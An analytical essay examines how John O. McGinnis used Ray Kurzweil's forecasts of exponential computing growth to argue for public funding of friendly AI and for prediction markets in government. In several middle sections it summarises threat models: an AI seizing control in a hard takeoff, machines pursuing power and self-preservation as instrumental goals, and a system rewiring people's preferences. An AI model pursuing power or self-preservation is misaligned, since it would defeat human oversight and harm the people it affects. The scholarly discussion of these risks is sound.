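# John O. McGinnis's use of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of accelerating technology

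## What did McGinnis take from Kurzweil?

John O. McGinnis is a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University. He held the Stanford Clinton Sr. chair in 2010 and the George C. Dix chair by 2016 (Legal Talk Network, 2016). He has argued that fast technological change should alter how governments gather information and make decisions. He has drawn on Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, for evidence that change is fast. Kurzweil founded a company for optical character recognition and speech synthesis in 1974 and later wrote several books forecasting machine intelligence. McGinnis used one of them, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

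McGinnis's borrowing from Kurzweil is easiest to trace in a short essay, *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), which cites Kurzweil in six of its 72 footnotes. The essay argued that the US government should support research into friendly AI (AI that will not use its autonomy to become a danger to humanity) instead of prohibiting or heavily regulating AI. McGinnis published it on April 19, 2010, in the online companion to his university's law review.

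Kurzweil makes three claims that need separate evidence: that computing power grows exponentially, that technology as a whole accelerates, and that machines will soon surpass human intelligence. McGinnis adopted the first almost entirely and the second in a looser form. On the third, he used Kurzweil only for a hardware estimate.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months to two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. According to Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject, the law began as an observation, not a law of nature, and became a target that chip makers set themselves.

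Kurzweil regards Moore's law as one episode in a much older process. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. He added a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, so the rate of growth itself increases.

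In Kurzweil's account, each technique follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off, and growth continues because a new technique takes over as the old one nears its limit. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers by speed per thousand dollars. It covers five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the chips to which Moore's law applies. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He later told the Computer History Museum (2013) that a dollar bought a trillion times more computation than a century before, and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars affected the curve.

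Computing per dollar can be measured, but Kurzweil extends the law to all technology and to the biological evolution before it, at a slower pace. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a doubling time of ten years for the overall rate of innovation, compared with about one year for information technology.

Kurzweil's best-known dates come from projecting the growth of computing power forward. He expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and has repeatedly named 2029, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes. He put the singularity, which he uses to mean a period when machine intelligence vastly exceeds human intelligence and merges with it, at 2045. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based that date on an estimate that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would reproduce the functions of one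 human brain, and 10²⁶ those of ten billion. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the capacity of all present human brains in a single year.

### Computing power

Four of the six footnotes concern computing power, and in these passages McGinnis asserts the claims as his own. He writes that a cell phone of 2010 is a thousand times more powerful and a million times cheaper than all the computers that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) housed in 1965. His source, cited in note 23, is an op-ed that Kurzweil wrote for the *Washington Post* in 2008, which also ran in The Christian Science Monitor as *Expect exponential progress*. Kurzweil compares the phone with one machine that cost $11 million in 2008 dollars, and he multiplies the two factors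 to get a billionfold gain in computing per dollar.

In the next sentence, Kurzweil forecasts another billionfold gain within 25 years. McGinnis leaves that out and instead cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) for the forecast that computers will probably be a million times more powerful in thirty years. A billionfold gain in 25 years takes 30 doublings, or one every ten months, while a millionfold gain in thirty years takes 20, or one every eighteen months.

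Even the smaller figure, a millionfold gain in thirty years, requires a doubling time at the fast end of the range McGinnis gives for Moore's law. A doubling time of eighteen months produces 20 doublings in thirty years, for a gain of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A doubling time of two years, which is also within his range, produces 15 doublings and a gain of 32,768 (2¹⁵), smaller by a factor of 32. McGinnis calls the millionfold gain likely without saying that it needs the faster rate.

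McGinnis cites page 67 of *The Singularity Is Near* in notes 26 and 27. He writes that Kurzweil "shows" that Moore's law is part of a more general exponential growth in computation that has been gaining force for over a hundred years, and his choice of verb implies that he agrees. He then retells the succession from electromechanical devices to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, leaving out relays, and infers that carbon nanotechnology, optical computing or quantum computing will probably keep the growth going once silicon reaches its physical limits. This is as close as he comes to adopting the law of accelerating returns. He uses the succession of techniques but leaves out the feedback loops that are supposed to explain it, so his prediction rests on the industry having found a successor each time so far.

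For the nearer future, McGinnis relies on Intel, which he reports as projecting that Moore's law would continue until at least 2029. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected in 2005 that Moore's law would end before 2020 and that three-dimensional molecular circuits would take over. McGinnis trusts Intel's projection because the company has a strong interest in telling software makers accurately what to expect. But Pat Gelsinger, the Intel executive he cites, was less definite. SYS-CON Media (2008) quoted Gelsinger as seeing "no end in sight", but also as comparing the forecast to driving on a foggy night, with about ten years of visibility at any time over the previous thirty.

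The only date McGinnis takes from Kurzweil in the essay is in note 29. It is the date of hardware parity, when a computer's processing capacity equals the estimated capacity of a human brain. McGinnis puts this between 2025 and 2030 if computing capacity keeps growing "as Moore's law predicts". He cites pages 125 to 127, at the end of the section in which Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity.

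Kurzweil's method there is to take a working model of a small brain region and scale it up. A simulation at the University of Texas needed about 10⁸ calculations per second to represent 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum. That is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the roughly 10¹¹ neurons of a whole brain. Another estimate was 10¹⁴, and Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be cautious. Simulating every neuron in detail, which he thought unnecessary for matching human abilities, would take about 10¹⁹. A personal computer in 2005 could perform a little over 10⁹. He projected that such a machine would reach 10¹⁶ by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialised chips and the idle capacity of other computers on the internet. McGinnis did not use the 2020 date, which Kurzweil preferred, and allowed five years beyond 2025. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec expected a thousand-dollar machine to reach brain capacity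 by about 2030, so the range covers both men's estimates, though McGinnis cites only Kurzweil for it.

Moore's law, as McGinnis defines it, does not lead to 2025 from Kurzweil's numbers. Going from 10⁹ to 10¹⁶ takes a little over 23 doublings, which would finish around 2040 at eighteen months each, or just after 2050 at two years each. Kurzweil gets to 2025 because he has computing per dollar doubling in less than a year, so by borrowing the date, McGinnis also borrowed the steep growth that he had declined to repeat from the op-ed. A smaller estimate of the brain's computing capacity would bring the date closer to 2025. Doublings every eighteen months would reach Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ in about 25 years, around 2030. McGinnis also makes a safer claim, that even at a slower pace he finds it hard to believe that parity will not come by the middle of the century. That is roughly what a two-year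 doubling gives on Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain.

McGinnis also leaves out the price. Kurzweil gave 2025 as the date when personal computers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed early in the 2010s, but McGinnis refers only to "a computer".

### Acceleration through history, and utopia

McGinnis commits himself less fully to the claim that technology as a whole accelerates. He says that "we live in an age of accelerating technology" and gives the exponential growth exemplified by Moore's law as the reason. But he attributes the claim that this acceleration has gone on throughout human history to "some theorists of technology", citing pages 17 to 19 of Kurzweil's book in note 64.

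In the charts on those pages, Kurzweil plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. According to The Kurzweil Library's text of the chapter, the same trend appears when Kurzweil combines fifteen lists of key events from different sources.

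McGinnis drops the biology from Kurzweil's account and keeps the human history. Agriculture took much longer to replace hunting and gathering than industry took to replace agriculture, and the post-industrial age is following more quickly still. The rest of his evidence comes from everyday observation. Electronics stores change their product lines within two years, Facebook altered student life within a few years, and the publication of law review articles changed more in six years than in the previous fifty. These examples make acceleration plausible to a reader in 2010, but they don't measure a rate or show that the change is exponential. McGinnis still relies on the idea at the end of the essay, where he argues that if technological acceleration may be "the fundamental phenomenon of our age", then assessing technology's consequences is an essential task for society.

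"At their extremes", McGinnis writes in note 37, some theorists like Kurzweil believe that AI will lead within fifty years to a technological utopia of very high incomes and very long, perhaps indefinite, lives. He reports this belief without endorsing it. Elsewhere in the essay, he raises the possibility that accelerating technology could radically extend human life, and he cites the law professor Glenn Reynolds on the role of biotechnology.

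Kurzweil would not accept the label "utopian." He describes the singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" on the first page of the chapter that introduces it. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he responded to the word "utopian" by warning that the same technologies bring dangers, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus. McGinnis's summary is fair on incomes and life spans, but it makes Kurzweil sound less worried than he was.

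McGinnis also mentions Kurzweil once without a footnote, when he observes that Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that humans would lose control of intelligent machines, did not disagree with Kurzweil about how powerful AI would become. This lets McGinnis present the forecast as one that an optimist and a pessimist share. Kurzweil similarly said in 2001 that he rejected Joy's remedy of relinquishment, meaning the abandonment of research that could lead to strong AI, but usually ended up defending Joy's view that the feared technologies were feasible. McGinnis also rejects relinquishment. He argues that states are military rivals and that a ban would be difficult to verify, and he does not cite Kurzweil for any of this argument.

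### Self-improving machines and the missing singularity

McGinnis uses "strong AI" to mean a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He says such machines would soon surpass people because the processes that produced them could rapidly improve them, and because machines can share information better than humans can. Kurzweil makes both points in *The Singularity Is Near*, but McGinnis doesn't cite those passages. He cites the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 article argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Kurzweil quotes the same argument in his first chapter, so both men drew on an older source.

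McGinnis does not use the terms most closely tied to Kurzweil in the essay's own prose. He never writes "law of accelerating returns", and "Singularity" appears only in the names of Kurzweil's book and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation whose work on friendly AI he cites. He does not mention people merging with machines, and he sets no year for strong AI, claiming only that machines which match and then surpass human intelligence are "quite plausible". The essay mentions the year 2029, but as Intel's date for Moore's law.

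## How much of the 2010 argument depends on fast AI progress?

Most of McGinnis's case for funding friendly AI requires only that strong AI is possible and that computers keep improving. His proposal for how the government should spend the money depends far more on when strong AI arrives.

His argument has five steps:

1. Strong AI is plausible enough to plan for.
2. Governments cannot stop it, because rival states want AI for military purposes and nobody could verify a ban.
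3. Strong AI need not be hostile, because machines would not inherit the motives that evolution gave to humans.
4. A friendly AI that stayed ahead of its rivals could help protect people from dangerous ones.
5. AI is the one accelerating technology that helps society assess all the others, so it deserves public support even apart from safety.

### Three premises for strong AI

McGinnis says strong AI can succeed only if three premises hold. First, functionalism must be true: thinking must not depend on the material that carries it out, so that an electronic system could think as well as a brain. Second, computers must have enough processing capacity to mimic human thought. Third, programmers must write software that can use that capacity. He cites Kurzweil only on hardware, so a reader could accept all of Kurzweil's charts and still doubt that strong AI is coming.

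McGinnis defends functionalism against the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding any Chinese. McGinnis replies that the person and the instructions together do understand Chinese. His policy arguments hardly depend on who is right, because the dangers and benefits he discusses come from what machines can do. A machine that understood nothing could still guide a weapon or analyse economic data.

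On software, McGinnis answers critics who said that AI had little to show for fifty years of work. Computers had been beating the best chess players since 1997, and by 2007 driverless cars could find their way through city traffic. He concedes that chess is a completely formal system and that driving poses a limited set of problems, but he expects AI to progress from predictable settings to more fluid ones. He also cites a report in *The Economist* that better algorithms had mattered as much as Moore's law for decades. These examples are good evidence that software was improving, but they don't show how long the remaining steps would take. He concludes only that strong AI is "quite plausible", which doesn't depend on a timetable, and says he is not trying to prove it will succeed.

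McGinnis puts no date on the software, so hardware parity between 2025 and 2030 does not give a date for strong AI. Progress could be slow, with parity near 2050 or software decades behind the hardware. It could go as projected, with parity on time and software keeping up. It could also be faster, with strong AI arriving early or improving very quickly once it exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), uses "hard takeoff" for an increase in power so fast that an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a "soft takeoff", AI also becomes far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for them to keep intervening.

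Slow progress in software could even make a hard takeoff more likely. If hardware kept getting cheaper while programmers struggled to write AI software, whoever finally succeeded could run thousands or millions of copies of it at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this a hardware overhang.

### Could governments stop it?

McGinnis set out to refute a proposal by Bill Joy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for limits on technologies that are too dangerous and on the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves.

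McGinnis discusses only AI, and his reply starts from rivalry between states. The US military had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007, and he doubts that any state would give up the computing behind such weapons. If the United States stopped alone, hostile states would have more reason to continue. A treaty would need inspectors, and he thinks they would have a harder task than nuclear inspectors. Nuclear weapons require substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, while there are many possible routes to strong AI, and research on it "can be done in a garage".

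The military rivalry would continue even if AI progressed slowly, since drones are useful long before strong AI exists. McGinnis's defence of battlefield robots doesn't depend on strong AI either. He argues that robots are less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons, that an army that risks only machines can use non-lethal force more often, and that robotic weapons favour the United States, which he regards as the best enforcer of peace. But slow progress would give diplomats more time. He says prohibitions are certain to fail under "current technology and current geopolitics", and both could change by 2050.

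Faster progress would raise the military stakes and leave less time for negotiation. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion that governments might not regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly McGinnis's strong AI) until a striking achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", convinced them that AGI was possible. Human-level AI might then arrive before governments had finished negotiating a treaty.

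The garage claim depends on the price of computing, so it relies on Kurzweil's forecasts more than McGinnis acknowledges. If an ordinary personal computer could match a brain by 2025, as Kurzweil projected, inspectors would have to watch millions of machines. If only a few enormous computers could do it, inspectors would have far fewer places to look. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who cite McGinnis, reply that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even limited surveillance might detect. The leading AI systems of 2026 fit their description better than McGinnis's, because companies train them in data centres costing billions of dollars. Their survey also reports a proposal to use AI as a treaty inspector that could report only violations, which would protect state secrets. If that worked, progress in AI would make a ban easier to verify.

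### Would strong AI want power?

McGinnis thinks people fear AI because they imagine it with human motives. Humans put their own welfare first, he argues, because animals that did so passed on more of their genes. AI has no such history, so in his view nobody should assume that it will try to evade constraints and take power. He got his account of friendly AI from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky (2001) made a similar point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky argued that people fear power because they live among humans, who have an innate tendency to abuse it.

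McGinnis allows that AI could develop a will to power, either because developers create it by having versions compete in a tournament, which would resemble evolution, or because the drive emerges unplanned from some line of research. He expects indifference to human welfare to be the greatest problem, but thinks it is much easier to cure than malice because programmers can make a machine weigh human values.

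Neither this argument nor the main objection to it depends on when strong AI arrives. Sotala and Yampolskiy find the idea that AI would have no motive to act against people intuitively appealing, but see strong theoretical arguments against it. They cite Omohundro and Bostrom, who argue that extra resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. A machine could therefore seek power without having inherited anything from evolution. The survey also gives reasons to doubt that an indifferent machine could easily be made to care about people. A machine programmed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

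Speed affects how much time people would have to find mistakes like that. With slow progress or a soft takeoff, developers could find and correct them in weak systems. In a hard takeoff, developers would have to get the machine's values right beforehand, and McGinnis's point about human motives would be much less reassuring.

### A friendly AI with a head start

McGinnis hopes that if friendly AI keeps "a head start in calculating power", people can use it to find ways of preventing dangers from other kinds of AI. He admits that success is not guaranteed.

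In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) had already suggested building AIs that comply with regulation and could help "detect and eliminate" those that do not. Hibbard also wanted governments to regulate AI, and criticised Kurzweil for preferring an open market. So the idea of a protective AI is not by itself a reason to prefer McGinnis's policy of funding AI without regulating it.

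A head start in calculating power alone would give a project little advantage. At the rates McGinnis gives for Moore's law, a two-year lead makes a computer only 2 to 2.5 times as powerful as its rivals. But if AI were rapidly improving its own software, a lead of even a few months might put one project too far ahead for the others to catch up. Faster progress therefore strengthens this part of the argument if the friendly project is ahead, but makes matters worse if a careless project is.

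Yudkowsky thought that a protective AI would need far more than a lead. He argued that if developers kept producing superintelligent systems, sooner or later one would be an aggressor. He therefore thought a friendly AI would probably become a single operating system for the whole solar system. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less specific, but they also say that, besides making some AIs safe, any solution must stop nearly all the others from doing considerable harm. McGinnis doesn't explain how his friendly AI would do that.

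The budget McGinnis proposes also makes a head start unlikely. He wants the friendly AI programme to begin as "quite modest and inexpensive", while he notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spends billions of dollars on military systems that need ever more computing capacity. A small programme might produce the best ideas about safety, but it would be very unlikely to have the most powerful computers.

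### AI as a way to assess other technologies

McGinnis's last argument depends on technology as a whole accelerating. New fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology may bring large benefits or disasters, and governments have to judge them quickly. McGinnis says AI can supply the analysis needed to regulate these fields, which the fields don't supply themselves, and he compares AI to a fire alarm. His example of a late warning is climate change, which few people saw coming when energy-intensive machines first spread. He adds that the military was already collecting more information from its drones than it could analyse.

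This part of McGinnis's argument does not depend on strong AI. He expects machines to help explain social phenomena and predict the effects of social trends even if they never exceed human intelligence. He expected computers to be generating testable hypotheses by 2020. More computing power would also let researchers test competing hypotheses against the data and run simulations under different conditions. He expects this to give a better idea of what might happen and how likely it is, but not precise predictions.

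With this fallback, the argument holds up well even if AI progresses slowly, as long as other technologies keep changing quickly. If they slowed down too, governments would have more time to assess them by ordinary means. But the fallback justifies only part of the proposal. A program that analyses climate data or economic statistics will not escape human control, so its usefulness is a reason to subsidise AI in general, not friendly AI in particular.

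If AI progresses quickly, it would itself become the technology most in need of assessment, and it might speed up research in other fields so much that officials couldn't keep up with its analysis. McGinnis expects AI to help with regulation only "insofar as artificial intelligence remains beneficent", so people would have to know that an AI was safe before relying on its advice about AI.

### Modest grants and a deadline

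McGinnis modelled his funding proposal on the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that pays for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. He preferred grants to detailed requirements because the government did not know what to require. He also doubted that a prize would work, since the government had no clear definition of a finished friendly AI. The programme would start small and could expand once it had been "shown to actually advance the goals of friendly AI".

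A small research programme is a sensible plan if AI progress is slow. Few people were working on the problem in 2010, so a large budget might have paid for a great deal of poor research. A small programme could train researchers and help them find out which questions were worth asking, and little money would be lost if strong AI never came.

The grant programme fits McGinnis's own hardware forecast less well. That forecast put hardware parity fifteen to twenty years after 2010. If each round of grants took five years to award, carry out and judge, the programme would have three or four rounds before then. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, computers would become about ten times more powerful during each round and about a thousand times more powerful over fifteen years. The panels might learn little about the machines of 2025 from safeguards that worked in the first round.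 Strong AI might come well after parity, but because of the hardware overhang, the government could not count on a gradual transition during those extra years.

The condition for expanding the programme makes this worse, because a government that cannot define friendly AI well enough to award a prize will also struggle to decide whether the grants are bringing it closer. Expert reviewers might still recognise progress without a formal definition, as they do in medicine, but medical researchers can test a treatment on patients, and nobody could test a safeguard on strong AI before it existed. A programme that grew as computers approached parity, whether or not its grants had shown results, would have suited McGinnis's forecast better. Under faster progress, the government would have needed to spend heavily from the beginning.

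Other lawyers have started from a similar premise and recommended much more than McGinnis did. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock agree with him that AI will be unusually difficult to regulate effectively. In its introduction to their essay, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) claims that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible has an overwhelmingly strong case for "radical efforts to preserve optionality", meaning efforts to keep society's options open. McGinnis thought strong AI was plausible and the stakes were enormous, so he could have reached a similar conclusion without any forecast of when it would arrive.

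### Why Joy reached the opposite conclusion

Joy expected as much from computers as McGinnis did. Until 1999 he thought Moore's law might reach physical limits around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics convinced him it could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, manufacturers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make intelligent robots possible. He concluded that people should stop before reaching that point.

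Kurzweil took a third position. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, he said they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment (Kurzweil, 2000). He thought abandoning a whole field would be economic suicide and drive the research underground, but he supported narrow bans, such as one on nanotechnology that could copy itself in a natural environment. Joy, Kurzweil and McGinnis all accepted rapid acceleration but recommended different policies, so the forecast cannot settle which of them is right.

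Joy and McGinnis disagree first about whether a ban could work. McGinnis compares AI with nuclear weapons, which states have refused to give up. Joy points to biological weapons, which the United States abandoned unilaterally because hostile states and terrorists could easily copy them once they were developed. Joy therefore sees easy copying as a reason not to develop a technology, while McGinnis expects it to lead others to develop the technology anyway. Joy considered verification difficult but not impossible, and he proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrets. McGinnis calls an ethical oath for scientists Joy's "principal idea" for enforcement, but the oath was only one part of that scheme, so his reply does not address most of it.

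They also disagree about defence. Joy argued that the new technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields against them in time, and that the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. If he was right, a protective AI would be another threat. McGinnis does not answer this objection, although his hopes for a friendly AI with a head start depend on Joy being wrong.

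Finally, McGinnis and Joy differ over how much risk is acceptable. McGinnis says that a "substantial possibility" of building friendly AI is enough to remove the existential threat. But that can still leave a substantial possibility of failure, which Joy was not willing to accept. Joy cited two estimates that he did not find encouraging: the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

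## What role did acceleration play in the 2013 book and afterwards?

In the 2010 essay, McGinnis used acceleration to argue for a policy on AI. He had widened his subject by November 2011, when the William and Mary Law Review published his article *Laws for Learning in an Age of Acceleration*. In *Accelerating Democracy* (Princeton University Press, January 2013), he applied the premise of acceleration to government as a whole. One chapter, which has the same title as the essay, covers AI, and other chapters cover regulation and bias in democratic decisions.

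### Why faster change calls for better forecasts

McGinnis gave a short version of the argument in an article for the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group. He argued that as computers become cheaper and more powerful, more fields come to depend on them and share in their "exponential progress". This produces new treatments and sources of energy, but also new weapons and the loss of jobs to machines. Governments must make decisions about all of these with less experience to guide them, so they need better predictions of their policies' effects, and computing also supplies the tools for making those predictions.

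McGinnis's account gives computing a larger role than Kurzweil's law does. The law covers technologies of every kind, including those that came long before computers, while in McGinnis's account computing speeds up the other fields. His claim is narrower and easier to test, but a field can use computers heavily without improving as fast as they do. For example, a laboratory may find a promising drug in a week and still need years of trials to show that it works.

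*Achieving Democracy with Technological Change*, a review on the website Law & Liberty, points out that by page 4 of the book McGinnis had warned that "mass disorientation" from rapid change could lead to wars and terrorism. He proposes a more modest remedy, in which governments find better ways of reaching goals that most people already share, such as economic growth and good schools, and voters choose the goals. He calls this "consequentialist democracy".

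### The growth figures

In the first chapter, McGinnis puts the growth of computing capacity at 58 per cent a year, of bandwidth at 28 per cent and of storage at 23 per cent. Small differences in annual rates become large ones within a decade:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 58% | 1.5 years | 97-fold |
| Bandwidth | 28% | 2.8 years | 12-fold |
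| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | 8-fold |

The figure for computing matches the fast end of the range McGinnis had given for Moore's law. It is well below Kurzweil's rate of doubling in less than a year, which means growth of more than 100 per cent a year.

A steady 58 per cent a year is exponential growth, but in Kurzweil's account the percentage itself also rises. Even at a steady rate, the amount of computing capacity added each year increases, and that may be all McGinnis needs, because governments have to deal with the amount of change and not its percentage rate. He also cites Bell's law, the observation by the computer engineer Gordon Bell that a new and cheaper class of computer appears about once a decade. That interval is also steady, whereas the gaps between milestones on Kurzweil's charts of history keep shrinking.

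McGinnis kept using Kurzweil's comparison between a phone and the computers at MIT in 1965. The Ripon Society article changes the 2010 essay's cell phone to a smartphone but keeps essentially the same figures that Kurzweil published in 2008. Moore's law would have made a phone roughly six to ten times more powerful over those five years, so by 2013 the comparison was an illustration rather than an up-to-date measurement.

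### Prediction markets

McGinnis recommends prediction markets more strongly than any other tool. People in these markets bet on future events, so the prices work as forecasts. If a contract that pays a dollar when a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, the traders put the candidate's chance at about 60 per cent. McGinnis's main example was the 2012 presidential election, which Northwestern University's *Accelerating Democracy With Big Data* (2013) also used to introduce the book. The day before the vote, a University of Iowa market predicted Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's vote shares more accurately than the average of the polls.

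McGinnis wanted pairs of prediction markets to assess bills. One would forecast economic growth if Congress passed a bill, and the other would forecast growth if it did not. The gap between the two prices would be the traders' estimate of the bill's effect on growth. US law prevented such markets from working effectively, so he asked Congress to legalise those with a genuine public policy purpose. He also wanted Congress to put important bills online ten days before a vote, to give people time to bet and experts time to comment.

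However, the gap between the prices can be misleading. If Congress passes stimulus bills mainly when the economy is getting worse, traders will expect lower growth with the bill than without it, even if they think it would help. Another of McGinnis's proposals avoids this problem. An agency unsure whether a safety rule protects workers could apply it to some companies chosen at random and compare their results with the rest.

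Ana Polo Alonso (2013), a speechwriter and political adviser who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, praised the idea of prediction markets but doubted that they would work for most policies. The markets are reliable only when many people trade, and she thought few would bother unless the event was as prominent as a presidential election. She added that they work well when the options are clear, but that nobody had yet shown they work when results are hard to judge.

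To answer the first of these doubts, McGinnis suggested that the government subsidise markets to attract traders and bar people with a direct interest in a rule from betting on it. He also argued that critics should compare the markets with the existing system, in which lobbyists make claims about regulations and lose nothing if they are wrong. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't help with results that are hard to judge. A market on road deaths can pay out when the government publishes the number, but if the question is whether a media rule improved the diversity of opinion, someone has to decide what counts as an improvement.

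The markets also don't depend on recent advances in computing. Alonso notes that Iowa's had been predicting elections better than Gallup's polls for decades. The Law & Liberty reviewer found McGinnis's account of acceleration convincing but called most of the book's recommendations "remarkably low-tech". They include looser campaign finance laws, legal protection for bloggers, an end to gerrymandering, and term limits, which would bring in younger legislators who know more about technology. The reviewer thought most of them would be worth pursuing without any acceleration.

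McGinnis could accept this and treat it as an advantage. If most of his proposals are good at any speed of change, they don't fail if Kurzweil is wrong. Acceleration is then mainly a reason to act on them sooner. McGinnis argued that the government should start experimenting with markets at once because "accelerating technology will raise the regulatory stakes in the future".

The reviewer also wished McGinnis had asked whether new technology would let a smaller state govern adequately. In the reviewer's view, much of modern government came from a change in political philosophy, not from technology, and free markets already gather scattered knowledge through prices. McGinnis's best reply is that markets are poorly suited to handling the dangers he fears most. A company that develops a dangerous technology may not pay for the harm it does to others, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.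 This reply does not justify the parts of government unrelated to such dangers.

Better forecasts would not settle every dispute about shared goals either. As the reviewer pointed out, people want both good schools and low taxes. A prediction market could estimate how much a tax cut would harm schools, but voters would still have to decide whether the cut was worth the harm.

### The chapter on AI

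Zachary David, who worked in algorithmic trading, recommended the book but called the AI chapter its biggest weakness. He objected in *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* that McGinnis's only source for current AI research was the Singularity Institute's work on friendly AI. David wrote that McGinnis also "heavily cites" Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, whom David placed in the same circle, and often cites the economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, who spoke at the institute's conferences.

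David thought this had led McGinnis to support the wrong research. Work on friendly AI at the time was mostly mathematical logic, so it was unlikely to produce tools for analysing policy. The median estimate for the arrival of strong AI was 2040. David preferred grants for machine learning, in which computers find good solutions to clearly defined problems. It had already produced speech recognition and spam filters. As a political example, he cited iSideWith, a website that compared users' opinions with those of the 2012 presidential candidates. He imagined extending it to recommend a vote in every contest on the ballot.

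McGinnis's best defence is that he used "friendly AI" more broadly than the institute did. He defined it as AI that "will not ultimately prove dangerous to humans", which could include machine learning. David conceded in a footnote that McGinnis would probably not object to a wider programme. In his article for the Ripon Society, McGinnis said he wanted AI to find patterns in events that people miss, and he supported President Obama's plan to map the human brain because he expected it to speed up AI. But a broad definition doesn't help officials decide which projects to fund, and McGinnis had learned about the subject from people who didn't work on machine learning.

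The later history of AI counts against both men. The most capable general-purpose systems of 2026 are products of machine learning, which McGinnis neglected. David recommended machine learning, but partly because it carried "significantly less risk" than research aimed at strong AI, and the two fields have since merged.

David also relayed the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that early AI systems might obey people completely and that "nasty people" would use them to do harm. By McGinnis's definition, a machine that helped a terrorist would not be friendly, so this worry is less an objection to his goal than an example of how much the goal includes.

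Relying on one circle of writers weakens the premise of acceleration less. The first chapter gives growth rates for measurable quantities, and a reader can check them without trusting anyone at the institute.

### Technology forecasts in regulation

McGinnis made his most practical use of acceleration in his 2013 *Comments on Draft 2013 Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs*, which he sent to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). This White House office reviews regulations and generally approves them only if their benefits exceed their costs. He asked it to make forecasts of technology "a central and formal part" of its cost-benefit analysis. He reasoned that regulators could ignore technology if it stood still, but that when it changes quickly, a rule's costs and benefits may soon be very different.

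His example of predictable change was Moore's law, which he expected to hold for another two decades. He said scientists had sometimes put off mathematical problems because later computers would solve them quickly. Suppose a calculation would take ten years on today's computers. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a scientist who waits three years can buy one that is four times as fast and finish in another two and a half years, for a total of five and a half.

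McGinnis applied similar reasoning to climate policy. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that scientists might develop plants that consume unusually large amounts of carbon. If regulators could predict such plants, McGinnis argued, they might delay some limits on emissions because cleaning up later would be cheap. But he also saw a case for acting sooner, because limits in the United States might lead companies to invent clean technology cheap enough for countries that had no limits of their own. Acceleration therefore doesn't favour either more regulation or less.

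Delaying action on emissions is much riskier than delaying a calculation. A scientist who waits for a faster computer loses a few years if it doesn't arrive, but emissions build up while regulators wait for a plant that may never exist. Moore's law doesn't help predict when biologists will produce one. McGinnis recognised that forecasting such a plant differs from forecasting computer speed, and he wanted to use prediction markets for technologies that don't improve on a regular schedule.

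A safer proposal in the same document was to write rules that change automatically when a particular technology appears. Companies would know in advance what to expect, and regulators would not have to guess the date. If the technology came twenty years late, the old rule would stay in force until it arrived.

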